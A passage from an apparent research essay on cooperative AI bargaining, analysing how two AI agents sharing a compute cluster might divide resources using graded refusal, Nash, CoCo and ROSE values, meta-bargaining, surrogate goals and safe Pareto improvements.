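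The test could also miss a decision that B's firm made earlier. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other would not. Someone inspecting its program would find the same demand in both cases. B's firm could likewise write a claim of 60 units into B because it expected A to join, and nothing in B's code would reveal that reason.

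How much this matters depends mainly on how confident agents are that others will back down. DiGiovanni himself suspects that Clippy has no good reason for its confidence. A needs to be more than 60% sure of B before opting out pays, even if B's claim is inflated no further than 50. B needs only a little over 33%, so the agent with the weaker claim under last year's shares is the one more likely to walk away from the procedure. (Programs that renegotiate after their demands clash, which DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) study, face a version of the same problem.)

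### What the agents still have to know

With graded refusal, the agents don't need a shared baseline. B can respond to a demand for 70 units in the same way whether A believes last year's shares are the right baseline, is pretending to believe it, or is a program that cannot change its demand. *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* describes this as turning fair division from a group task into an individual one.

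But each agent still needs its own idea of what is fair, and the method works best when the agents' ideas are already close. Yudkowsky assumed that the agent had such an idea, and an agent using the method will enforce a greedy one as strictly as a moderate one. If B believed that it deserved 79 units and A only 21, B would accept an equal split one time in thirty. If A also believed that it deserved 79 units and B only 21, Armstrong's rule would give them 21 units each, saving only 2 of the 60 units that a blockade destroys.

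An agent also has to decide when to use the method. Arbital says that nobody should reject the "offer" of a field that yields an unfair amount of grain. When a reader of Samin's post asked whether a driver should refuse to swerve for a boulder, Samin replied that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody sent to influence drivers.

These answers bring back the baseline of what the other side would do if it couldn't influence the target. Suppose A can't go below 70 units because of a training accident that nobody benefited from. B should treat A like the natural boulder and take 30 units, since it would lose 4 units by randomising and deter no one. If A's firm built A that way to win concessions, B should randomise. B may need the history of A's training to tell the two cases apart.

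Each agent must also know what the other would get without a deal. Suppose B thinks A would get 20 units in a blockade, but A expects 35. B accepts A's demand for 70 with a probability of 0.6, expecting this to hold A to an average of 50 units. A instead calculates that the demand is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 35 = 56 units, which is more than 50, so it makes the demand. This happens even if B is right about the blockade, because A acts on its own estimate. To deter A, B would have to base its acceptance rate on A's estimate, which B believes is wrong, and accept at most about 43% of the time.

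B can't safely ask A for that figure, either. If A would get 20 units without a deal but convinced B that it would get nothing, B would accept the demand about 71% of the time and A could expect nearly 56 units. A bargainer usually wants to look as though it could manage without a deal, but here A gains by looking vulnerable. If B instead judges fairness by Nash's rule, A gains by looking less vulnerable, because that rule gives A more when a blockade would hurt it less.

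Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in. An agent with partial knowledge should accept only as often as is safe in the worst case. If B knows only that A would get between 20 and 45 units in a blockade, B can accept a demand for 70 at most 20% of the time. At that rate B expects 22 units, barely more than the 20 it would get by always refusing.

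## Agreeing on a baseline before bargaining begins

Even when A and B both use graded refusal, they waste an average of 20 units a year because each bargains from its own baseline. They could save those units by agreeing on one baseline before they bargain.

The simplest shared baseline is a fixed split, such as 60/40. But the agents will have other disputes, some over resources that nobody has divided before, so they need a rule that gives a baseline in each new case. Both agents must get the same answer when they apply the rule to facts they both know. The shares must add up to no more than the total available, and both agents must prefer them to a breakdown in bargaining. The rule should also give neither agent a reason to make a breakdown worse for the other, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

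### How Nash's rule rewards threats

With a disagreement point of (20, 20), Nash's rule gives each agent 50 of the cluster's 100 units. Suppose A finds a harsher way to block B's jobs, so that failing to agree would leave A with 15 units and B with none. The agents now have 85 units to gain from a deal. Each gets half of that on top of its no-deal payoff, so A gets 15 + 42.5 = 57.5 units and B gets 42.5. A gains 7.5 units from the harsher threat without carrying it out, even though its own no-deal payoff is 5 units lower than before.

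If *a* and *b* are the no-deal payoffs of A and B, A's share is

50 + (*a* − *b*) / 2

A threat therefore pays whenever it would cost the other side more than it costs the side making it.

Nash's 1950 paper took the disagreement point as given, but in 1953 he let the bargainers choose it. In the 1953 model, as *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates it, each player first chooses a threat. Then, knowing both threats, each demands a payoff. They cooperate if some joint plan satisfies both demands, and otherwise they carry out their threats.

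Suppose B has the same weapon as A, and neither gets any units if both use it. Their shares after bargaining depend on which blockade each threatens:

| | B threatens the ordinary blockade | B threatens the harsher one |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens the ordinary blockade | (50, 50) | (42.5, 57.5) |
| A threatens the harsher one | (57.5, 42.5) | (50, 50) |

Each agent does better with the harsher threat, whatever the other does, so both choose it. They end up at 50/50 again, but a breakdown would now destroy all 100 units instead of 60. The larger loss doesn't matter in Nash's theory, because rational bargainers always reach a deal, but it matters a lot if talks sometimes fail.

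### The CoCo value

The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", extends the same logic to any game in which two players can pay each other. Each player first gets half of the largest total they could produce together. This split is then adjusted using a hypothetical contest in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The loser of that contest gives the winner half of the winner's lead.

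Suppose B controls the cluster's scheduler, and A can do nothing except pay B in units. B has three options:

| B's choice | A gets | B gets | Total | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared schedule | 70 | 30 | 100 | −40 |
| B's own jobs first | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Block A's jobs | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The largest total is 100, so each agent starts with 50. If B couldn't block A's jobs, its best lead would be 20 units, and the CoCo value would give B 60 and A 40. Because B can block them, its best lead is 30, so B gets 65 and A gets 35. B does better by putting its own jobs first than by blocking, so the option to block gains B 5 units only because blocking would hurt A.

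*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by Diffractor, objects to this feature. If one player gains an option that it doesn't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value gives the first player an extra $500. Players who adopt the rule therefore have a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting each other.

The CoCo value is the only rule that meets a list of conditions, but it doesn't resist threats, so a rule that does has to break at least one of them. Diffractor gives up the condition that a player never loses by gaining more options. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, and any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel could leave the driver worse off, because the opponent could then demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

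Diffractor first suggested that if talks fail, the agents should fall back on a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither gains by deviating. The agents would split any gains beyond this baseline equally. Neither would be choosing a fallback just because the other side dislikes it. However, a game usually has many correlated equilibria, and the agents would have to choose one.

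A reader of the essay also objected that players would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, so that hostile behaviour became their honest best response. A firm exploits this loophole when it builds an agent that values blocking for its own sake. The reader considered using the actual outcome of failed bargaining as the fallback, but when agents avoid a conflict, nobody finds out how it would have gone.

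### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It is easy to calculate when only one side can act. That side receives the most it could get by pursuing its own interest, and the other side receives the rest of the largest possible combined payoff.

In the scheduler game, B could get 40 units by putting its own jobs first. A therefore gives B 10 units to run the shared schedule, which leaves A with 60 and B with 40. (Strictly, A adds a token amount so that B prefers the deal.) The option to block does not affect this deal, because B would never choose it for its own sake.

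For games of this kind, the ROSE value is provably the only result that meets five conditions. Each player gets at least what it can secure alone, the players waste nothing, duplicate options make no difference, B never loses by having more options, and B gains nothing from options that only destroy payoffs. The proof changes B's options one step at a time:

1. Give B only the shared schedule and a button that produces 60 units for A and 40 for B. B can secure 40 by pressing the button, and A gets at least 60 whatever B does. The total is at most 100, so the result must be (60, 40).
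2. Let B also destroy any amount of either side's payoff. By the last condition, the result stays the same.
3. Add B's other two schedules. B could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the button and destroying some units, so these are duplicates and the result stays the same.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. B has lost options, so it gets no more than 40. It can still secure 40 by putting its own jobs first, so it gets exactly 40, and A gets the other 60.

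When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages over who moves first. The first mover commits to an action and pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead of the selfish response it would otherwise make. The first mover picks the action that leaves it with the most after this payment. The second mover then pays the first to switch to the joint plan with the highest total payoff, and keeps what is left.

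Suppose A and B each choose whether to run jobs normally or block. If both run normally, the software keeps last year's quotas of 70 units for A and 30 for B. If either blocks, each gets 20. When one agent moves first and runs normally, the other does best by running normally too, so the ROSE value is 70/30. The CoCo value is 50/50, because B can eliminate A's lead by blocking. But if the software resets to equal quotas each year, both rules give 50/50.

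So in this version of the cluster, A would want the agents to adopt the ROSE value, and B would want the CoCo value. B could fairly complain that a rule that ignores B's threat also gives A whatever the software happened to have allocated to it last year.

The ROSE value has other proven advantages. With any number of players, it is efficient and gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. A small change in payoffs changes the result only slightly. Adding new ways to destroy other players' payoffs doesn't change the result if they do the same damage whatever the victim does.

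Conditional threats still work under the ROSE value, as its inventor admits, but it limits what they can win. Suppose that in the scheduler game A can set a trap that leaves B with nothing if B puts its own jobs first, but does no harm if B runs the shared schedule. If A moves first and sets the trap, B can get only 30 units, so A keeps 70 instead of 60. If B moves first, A still gets 60, so A averages 65 over the two orders. A more destructive trap would not increase A's gain, because B can always fall back on the shared schedule. Under the CoCo value, more destructive threats win more.

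Threats to block the cluster are usually conditional too, since A would carry them out only if B refused its terms. If the only possible results are an agreement and a no-deal payoff of (15, 0), the ROSE value gives A 57.5 units, as Nash's rule does. The protection therefore depends on whether the agents can tie a blockade to particular terms, a kind of commitment that AI agents may be good at.

Nobody has proved that a solution based on the ROSE value always exists when the agents have no common currency for payments. Some bargaining problems also have several such solutions, so the agents could agree on the rule and still disagree about the result.

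### The baker who has already paid

A reader of the ROSE proposal raised the case of a baker who has made bread and can give it to a customer or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value the customer pays him one cent. If the bread is worth $5 to her, the CoCo value gives him $2.50, because it counts his power to throw the bread away. So a rule that ignores threats can also remove the bargaining power that lets an honest seller make a living.

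The reader answers that the baker should phone the customer before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, he can still keep that dollar by not baking, so the customer has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she can either pay $1.01 whatever happens or promise to pay $2.02 if she does want it.

The agents therefore have to agree on the baseline before either side pays the costs that the deal is meant to cover. If B's firm repairs the cluster first and negotiates afterwards, A can treat the repairs as free. Agreeing early also protects against threats, because neither firm has yet built anything to threaten with. But an early agreement needs more commitment, because one side may later want to back out. For example, a customer who turns out to want the bread would rather pay a cent than the $2.02 she promised.

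### Norms against threats

Building a threat uses resources even if nobody carries it out. Suppose each firm must spend the equivalent of 5 units to develop the harsher blockade, and the agents divide the cluster by Nash's rule. If only A's firm develops it, that firm ends up with 52.5 units and B's with 42.5. If both do, the agents split the cluster equally and each firm ends up with 45. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents would remove it if they ignored the blockades when dividing the cluster.

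*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models this kind of waste mathematically. Two parties claim the same land. Each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods, and more guns give it a better chance of winning a fight. Extra land is worth less the more a party has, so both would rather share the land than gamble on winning all of it. They know in advance which rule they will use to share it.

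The model compares three rules:

- **Split the surplus:** both sides gain equally compared with fighting.
- **Equal sacrifice:** both sides lose equally compared with their best possible deal, which is the one that leaves the other side no better off than fighting.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** each side's gain is proportional to the most it could gain, which makes this rule a compromise between the other two.

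When the two sides are alike, each gets half the land under every rule, so all the guns are wasted. The sides make the most guns when they split the surplus, fewer under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the fewest under equal sacrifice, which depends least directly on what would happen in a fight. Both sides are therefore best off with equal sacrifice.

The ranking follows from how each rule distributes the loss from an extra gun. If the parties split the surplus, they share the lost production, but only the party that makes the gun improves its bargaining position. Under equal sacrifice, a party that makes a gun lowers its own best possible deal, and it benefits only because the gun also lowers the other side's.

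Anbarci and colleagues conclude that public statements against making threats may not be mere hypocrisy, since a norm that gives threats less influence saves real resources. However, they found numerically that there may be no rule both sides prefer, though only when the sides differ substantially.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the cluster, where each unit is worth the same to an agent however many it has, and all three rules give A 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2 units. To remove the incentive to build weapons, A and B would need a rule that doesn't depend on the blockade. They could keep using such a rule only as long as neither could get more than its agreed share by fighting.

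An outside arbitrator might be able to discourage such spending without knowing much about the dispute. *Benevolent Mediation in the Shadow of Conflict* (Esteban, 2018) models an arbitrator who knows nothing and two parties who know everything and can waste money trying to influence the ruling. The paper proposes a procedure that keeps this waste to a minimum.

### Bargaining over which rule to use

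In what economists call meta-bargaining, the parties disagree about which rule to use and bargain over the rule. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) with first treating different bargaining solutions as the parties' different notions of fairness.

In van Damme's procedure, each player names a bargaining solution. The solution must be efficient and symmetric, must not depend on the scale of the players' payoffs, and must not leave a player worse off when the other becomes more averse to risk. Each player then demands what its solution gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the players rule out every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded, apply their solutions to the outcomes that remain, and make new demands.

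In the earlier case where B's firm has no use for more than 50 units, Nash's rule gives 50/50 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 60/40. A names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and demands 60 units, while B names Nash's rule and demands 50. Together they demand 10 units more than are available. Once the agents rule out anything above 60 for A, A's largest possible gain is smaller, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives A about 54.3 units. In the following rounds A demands about 52.0, then 51.0, and continues falling towards 50.

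B's demand stays at 50 throughout because Nash's rule gives the same answer when other possible agreements are ruled out. A player who names this rule therefore never has to lower its demand. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that Nash's solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both players name it, neither can gain by naming another.

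Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows that van Damme's procedure can fail to produce an efficient result and offers a modified version that keeps his conclusion. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) shows that the outcome is still Nash's solution when any number of players can name any bargaining solution.

*A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) contains the most damaging result for A and B. Under a different mechanism, adapted from one by the economist Youngsub Chun, the egalitarian solution is the only one that is always an equilibrium choice. That solution gives both sides equal gains, whatever the scale of their payoffs. The notion of fairness that agents adopt therefore depends on the procedure for choosing it, and an agent that understands this will argue about the procedure.

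A's more basic complaint is that bargaining solutions do not depend on history, so A cannot name "last year's shares" as its solution. It could name an asymmetric rule that happens to give it 70 units, but van Damme's procedure excludes such rules. A would therefore give up its argument just by agreeing to the procedure.

### Does the disagreement ever end?

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes this as a regress, with "incompatibility problems all the way down". Choosing a rule favours one side, so the agents have to bargain over the rule. Choosing a method for settling that dispute also favours one side.

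One reply is that less may be at stake at each successive level. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure for players who propose different solutions. Each round improves the disagreement point, and in the limit the players waste nothing.

In a simple version for the cluster, A wants last year's proportions and B wants equal shares. Both principles give A at least 50 units and B at least 30, so the agents allocate those amounts first. They then apply their principles to the remaining 20 units. A proposes 14 for itself and 6 for B, while B proposes 10 each. Both proposals give A at least 10 and B at least 6, so only 4 units remain in dispute. Repeating the process reduces the disputed amount to 0.8 units, then 0.16, and the shares approach 62.5 for A and 37.5 for B. After a few rounds, the remainder would be small enough that the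 agents could settle it with a coin toss.

This works only if neither agent can put the shares already set aside at risk by blocking the whole cluster over the last 4 units. A similar problem came up in the discussion of *Cooperative Oracles*. A reader suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the efficient outcomes left after the first round. The reply was that players could originally rule out outcomes through their own actions, but not once only the efficient ones were left.

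Bargaining in small steps doesn't stop threats from influencing the result, either. Esteban and Sákovics's *Endogenous bargaining power* also treats an agreement as the limit of a series of partial agreements, but in its model each step reflects the parties' relative power, so an agent with a better weapon could gain a little at every step.

The agents also have to agree on the procedure. A would do better with the one that gives it 62.5 units, and B with one that leads to an equal split, so 12.5 units depend on that choice. This is less than the original 20, but the stakes won't necessarily keep falling, because either agent can propose another procedure that suits it better. Smaller stakes also make no difference to an agent that always refuses anything below its baseline.

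Torges acknowledges that many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to look together for principles that both sides can accept. That would end the regress, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

### What developers could settle in advance

Torges thinks AI developers are in a better position to agree than the systems they build, because they know less about who would benefit. Suppose the two firms choose a rule before they know which of them will have the larger share. If each has an even chance of having it, each can expect 50 units from a rule based on last year's shares (half of 70 plus half of 30) and 50 from an equal split. Neither firm minds which rule they choose, and both want to avoid a blockade, which would leave them with 20 units.

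This advantage disappears as the firms learn more. If A's firm becomes 90% sure that it will have the larger share, it can expect 66 units from last year's shares and still only 50 from an equal split. B's firm can expect only 34 from last year's shares. The lawsuit experiments also support early agreement, because pairs settled more often when they read the evidence before learning which side they were on.

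Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about the exact size of a gain, which makes them more willing to accept any workable arrangement. He thinks AI systems are less likely to share this tendency.

Human cultures that developed separately are a rough parallel to AI agents whose baselines are developed separately. Torges cites a study in which average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while offers by Western university students usually averaged between 42% and 48%. Most studies that pair people from different cultures find that they cooperate less than people from the same culture do. Torges considers this weak evidence, because the players may have distrusted strangers.

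Developers could try to make their systems compatible. A machine-learning system's bargaining rule may be only implicit in what it has learned, so Torges suggests that developers agree on things they can control, such as rewards, training environments and the instructions given to people who rate the system's behaviour. They could also adopt a common procedure for high-stakes negotiations, or shared written guidelines for systems that follow instructions in ordinary language. Industry forums and standards bodies could host the talks between developers.

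DiGiovanni mentions a form of this idea in his 2026 model of AI bargaining. A developer could put strong norms of impartiality into a model specification, a document that sets out how its AI system should behave and that outsiders can audit. He lists this as a partial commitment, which limits how an agent will bargain without fixing its demands.

An auditor could test an agent for impartiality by giving it the same dispute twice with the roles reversed. The agent would fail if it appealed to last year's shares when it had 70 units and to equality when it had 30, but it would pass if it appealed to the same principle both times. If each firm picked one of these two principles at random, A and B would have incompatible baselines one time in four, when A appealed to last year's shares and B to equality. If each firm instead picked the principle that favoured it, their baselines would be incompatible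 every time. To rule out incompatible baselines, the specification would also have to state whether past shares count.

The auditor would need to test the trained system as well as read the document. Norm-adaptive policies could help where two specifications differ, since agents with these policies can switch to a principle that both sides recognise.

Once the agents share a baseline, their refusal to give in to extortion helps enforce it. If both specifications call for an equal split and A's firm secretly builds its agent to demand 70, B refuses and A gets 20 units instead of 50. Torges argues more generally that such agreements are largely self-enforcing, because a side that departs from them hurts itself. This holds only if the other side will not give way. If B would rather take 30 units than 20, and A's firm knows it, A's firm gains by cheating.

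Alternatively, the developers could build a single system together, which would leave no separate agents to bargain. Torges prefers this as a way to prevent conflict and thinks it would be harder to back out of. But the developers would still have to agree on whose goals the system serves and how to divide ownership, and run a joint organisation. He knows of no case in which separate parties merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem. Such parties have usually agreed on standards instead.

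Developers may not reach either kind of agreement. They may not know that the problem exists, and antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree on. Timing also matters, because other developers can adapt to a clear leader's choice, but in a close race each may lock in its own choice before seeing anyone else's. If developers release new versions repeatedly, one may accept some failed bargains now in the hope that the others will adopt its rule later.

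Torges also considers how systems might become compatible without an agreement. Developers could run tournaments between their systems, or regulators could require them to test each new system against existing ones before release. Testing would reveal clashes before they did much harm. But if latecomers have to adapt to the systems already in use, every developer has a reason to release first.

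## Making failed bargaining less costly

Agents that can't agree on a baseline may still agree on what to do if their talks fail. Both firms would be better off if the blockade destroyed fewer than 60 units, whichever of them is right about last year's shares.

### A milder blockade

Suppose A and B change only what they do when both would have blocked each other. Each now slows the other's jobs instead, so both finish 25 units of work rather than 20. Their demands and their rules about when to refuse stay the same.

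This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea for people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether these people could safely improve on this by jointly giving other instructions, such as to consider only some strategies or to value the outcomes differently.

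Only one result changes in the earlier table of payoffs from holding and giving way:

| | B holds to 50 | B is ready to give way |
|---|---|---|
| A holds to 70 | (20, 20) becomes (25, 25) | (70, 30) |
| A is ready to give way | (50, 50) | (60, 40) |

No agent is worse off in any cell. An ordinary compromise isn't safe in this sense, because agreeing on 60/40 leaves A 10 units worse off if B would have given way.

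That difference matters when each agent is confident that the other won't hold. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will hold, and B thinks there is a 20% chance that A will. A then expects 65 units from holding and B expects 44. These total 109, so no division of the cluster can give both agents what they expect. The milder blockade raises these expectations to 65.5 and 45, so both agents can prefer it without settling who is overconfident.

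It also fits a policy of refusing extortion. B should have 30 units by A's baseline, and A should have 50 by B's baseline. If they clash, each gets only 25, so neither profits from what the other regards as extortion.

DiGiovanni describes a more ambitious version, in which the agents simulate the conflict and honour the result. Single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies, is a rough historical precedent. But in the cluster, A and B do equally well in a blockade, so sharing all 100 units in proportion to the result of a perfect simulation would give them 50 each. B would get its full demand by failing to agree, and would have no reason to accept last year's shares again.

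### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something designers make an agent care about so that others will threaten that thing instead of what the agent's owner values. For example, A's firm could put 50 worthless tokens on a server and build A to mind losing a token as much as losing a unit of computing.

Suppose last year's quotas are in force and B demands 50 units. If A refuses, B can block A's jobs, which leaves each of them with 20 units. B can instead delete the tokens, but the server allows this only if B gives up 9 units of its own computing. B then has 21 units, and A's firm still has 70. If A is equally likely to give in to either threat, B does slightly better by threatening to delete the tokens. Whenever B carries out that threat, A's firm keeps 50 units it would have lost if B had blocked A's jobs.

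The charge for deleting tokens matters because B would make more threats if deletion were free. A must also respond to threats against the tokens as it would to threats against its jobs. If it gave in less often, B would go back to threatening the jobs, and if it gave in more often, it would be easier to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition concession equivalence. A's designers could meet it with a rule about when to concede, without changing A's preferences more broadly. The one unit B saves compensates it for the risk that A doesn't really care about the tokens, though it may also raise B's demands a little.

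DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the tokens has something to lose when it chooses its demand. But if A's firm chooses the demand after protecting its jobs with a surrogate goal, it might ask for 75 units because only the tokens are at risk.

### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's code could build the milder blockade into their programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study two players who submit programs at the same time. Each player chooses the program that looks best given its beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players can clash.

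A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default. A's default could be to demand 70 units and block if B refuses. The renegotiation program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. It applies a rule that replaces this outcome with one at least as good for both sides, and checks whether the other program's rule chooses the same replacement.
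4. If the replacements match, it plays its part in the new outcome. If they don't, it acts as its default would have acted against the other default.

In the cluster, the two defaults lead to (20, 20). If both programs replace this with (25, 25), the agents slow each other's jobs but do not escalate further.

A selfish player has a reason to use such a program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or chooses a different replacement, the result is the same as without renegotiation. If the replacements match, the result is at least as good for the player and may be better.

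This argument assumes that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. If B demanded 60 units from any agent willing to soften a blockade, A could lose by being willing. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible, because a renegotiation program treats an opponent that won't renegotiate exactly as its default program would. But an opponent might judge by cruder signs, and in his agenda DiGiovanni raises the possibility that agents which opt out will bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all. Looking at the other side's program before committing carries a similar danger, because it also shows a wish to avoid conflict.

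The players may also want different replacements. If A's program replaces the blockade with (45, 25) and B's replaces it with (25, 45), the replacements don't match, so the blockade goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution lets each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Otherwise the defaults apply. Each set can depend on the other program, because an extra option that helps against one opponent might displace a better outcome against another.

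In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 points to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's. The second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 point to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. The first assistant could instead accept its favourite slot and any slot that is no better for either employer, which here is the third. If the other assistant also accepts the first slot, they meet then. If it doesn't, they may still meet in the third.

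The paper proves that, under its assumptions, players will choose programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. The first two slots are efficient, and each employer gets at least 1 point in both, so each is guaranteed at least 1 point, which rules out the clash in which both get nothing.

To see why players would choose such programs, suppose a clash would leave both sides below their guaranteed payoffs. Each player can add replacements that give the other side exactly its guaranteed payoff and give itself at least its own. The other side gets no more than it would in its worst efficient deal, so it has little reason to respond with harder terms. The theorem assumes that players are certain of this, and that they add acceptable outcomes when doing so does not make them worse off. If both players reason this way, their sets overlap.

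### The guarantee in the cluster

In the cluster, every division of all 100 units is efficient, even one that gives everything to one agent. Each agent's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore zero. The theorem guarantees them (0, 0), which is worse than the blockade.

Leaving out divisions that are worse than the blockade for one agent doesn't help. A's share then ranges from 20 to 80, and the guarantee is 20 units each, which is what they get by blocking. The guarantee becomes useful only if the agents can rule out more:

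| Possible range of A's share | Guaranteed to A | Guaranteed to B | Units they may still waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 to 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 to 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The possible waste equals the width of the range. For the last row, the agents would have to make it impossible for A to demand more than 70 units or B more than 50. These limits are easier to agree on than a single division, because neither agent wants more anyway, but the agents must still agree on which divisions are acceptable.

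DiGiovanni's agenda describes the 2024 result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the cluster, that would mean 50 units for A and 30 for B. The theorem supports those figures only in the last row, where 70 and 50 are the most that A and B could demand. Without this restriction, the two agents could still use renegotiation programs and might well settle on (25, 25) after a clash, but they would have no proof that their replacements would match.

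### When a cheaper failure raises demands

The milder blockade is safe if the agents keep their original strategies, but it gives them a reason to change. A should hold to its demand only if it thinks the probability that B will hold is below a certain threshold, and the milder blockade raises that threshold from 25% to about 29%. B's threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

A much milder blockade has a much larger effect. Suppose a clash led to (50, 30), giving each agent what it would get by surrendering. Each should then hold unless it is certain that the other will hold, and even then it loses nothing by holding.

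Suppose A thinks B is 50% likely to hold, and B thinks A is 60% likely to hold. With the full blockade, each does better by being ready to give way, and they settle on 60/40. If the blockade is softened to a fallback of (50, 30), both hold and end up with the fallback, so each gets 10 units less than under the full blockade.

This may happen in practice, since the option to walk away left the students in Oslo and Copenhagen no better off overall.

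The problem is smaller for agents that refuse extortion regardless of the consequences. They would clash anyway, so a fallback of (50, 30) would save 40 units without changing their behaviour. But the firms that build them might program them to demand more once they knew that a clash would do less damage.

DiGiovanni names two safeguards against inflated demands, both of which also matter for graded refusal. Participation independence means that an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

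If A holds to 70 only because it expects a mild fallback, it can meet the first condition but not the second. If B then opted out and held to 50, both firms would suffer a blockade that A's original strategy would have avoided.

Participation independence is enough in the 2024 model, where the players commit at the same time and hold the beliefs described above. DiGiovanni is less sure of the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important. Its advantage is that meeting it doesn't make an AI system more likely to clash with systems that refuse to take part.

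He also acknowledges a flaw in the 2024 programs that name sets of replacements. They offer their fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressively it bargains, so an opponent has little to lose by asking for more. Making the offer depend on the opponent's behaviour looks like a simple fix, but he has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

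Renegotiation programs work only if agents can read each other's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that need only *ex post* verifiable commitments, promises whose breach an observer could detect from the players' actions. Courts or fear of a bad reputation could enforce such promises, so people and firms could use them too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also have a way to stop demands from rising. They look for a new game with the same strategic structure as the old one, in which each side's new payoff is its old payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. They assume players will treat such games alike. If so, players who would have held in the old game will hold in the new one too.

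In one example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2 points, and if both send their navies, each gets −10. If both countries expect to get close to 5 points, no agreement can satisfy them, because the most they can get in total is 7.

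They can instead play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have already agreed what to do in each case, using lotteries where necessary, so that every payoff is 60% of the old one plus 2 points. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 2 instead of 0. Two announcements are worth 3.2 points each instead of 2. If both write "navy", the formula gives −4 points each instead of −10, which they can achieve with an even chance of war or joint control. (The paper gives −5.5 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

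The countries can improve even the winning and losing outcomes because the seaway is worth more in total if one country controls all of it, but by default neither claims all of it.

A and B have no such slack. The 70/30 and 50/50 divisions already use every unit, so a new game can't improve either one for one agent without hurting the other. A's payoffs of 70 and 50 must therefore stay the same, and the only formula of this kind that leaves them unchanged also leaves 20 unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove more generally that if a two-player game has at least two different efficient results that the players might reach by default, no token game of this kind can improve on it.

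If the agents' usual deals were less efficient, a token game could help. Suppose every deal left 10 units idle, so that A got 65 and B got 25 when B gave way. The agents could agree to replace every payoff with 95% of its original value plus 5 units. A would then get 66.75 and B 28.75 from that deal, and each would get 24 from a blockade. The improvement is modest, but neither agent would have a new reason to hold out.

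Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study disarmament, a commitment not to use certain actions. A and B could promise not to use the full blockade and keep only the milder one. An observer could easily check this, but it would change the game's structure, as seen in the higher thresholds for holding.

Their third method lets both players reveal what they would have done by default and promise to act on that information. If both can do this credibly, a safe improvement exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is inefficient. The blockade is inefficient, so this method could give A and B the milder version.

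Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that being able to reveal one's default is a strong assumption. It could hold if everybody knows that someone will follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. A and B might reveal their defaults by depositing their programs with a third party before anyone suggests a milder blockade. Once they know about the suggestion, each has a reason to claim that it would have held firm.

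### Does the baseline problem return?

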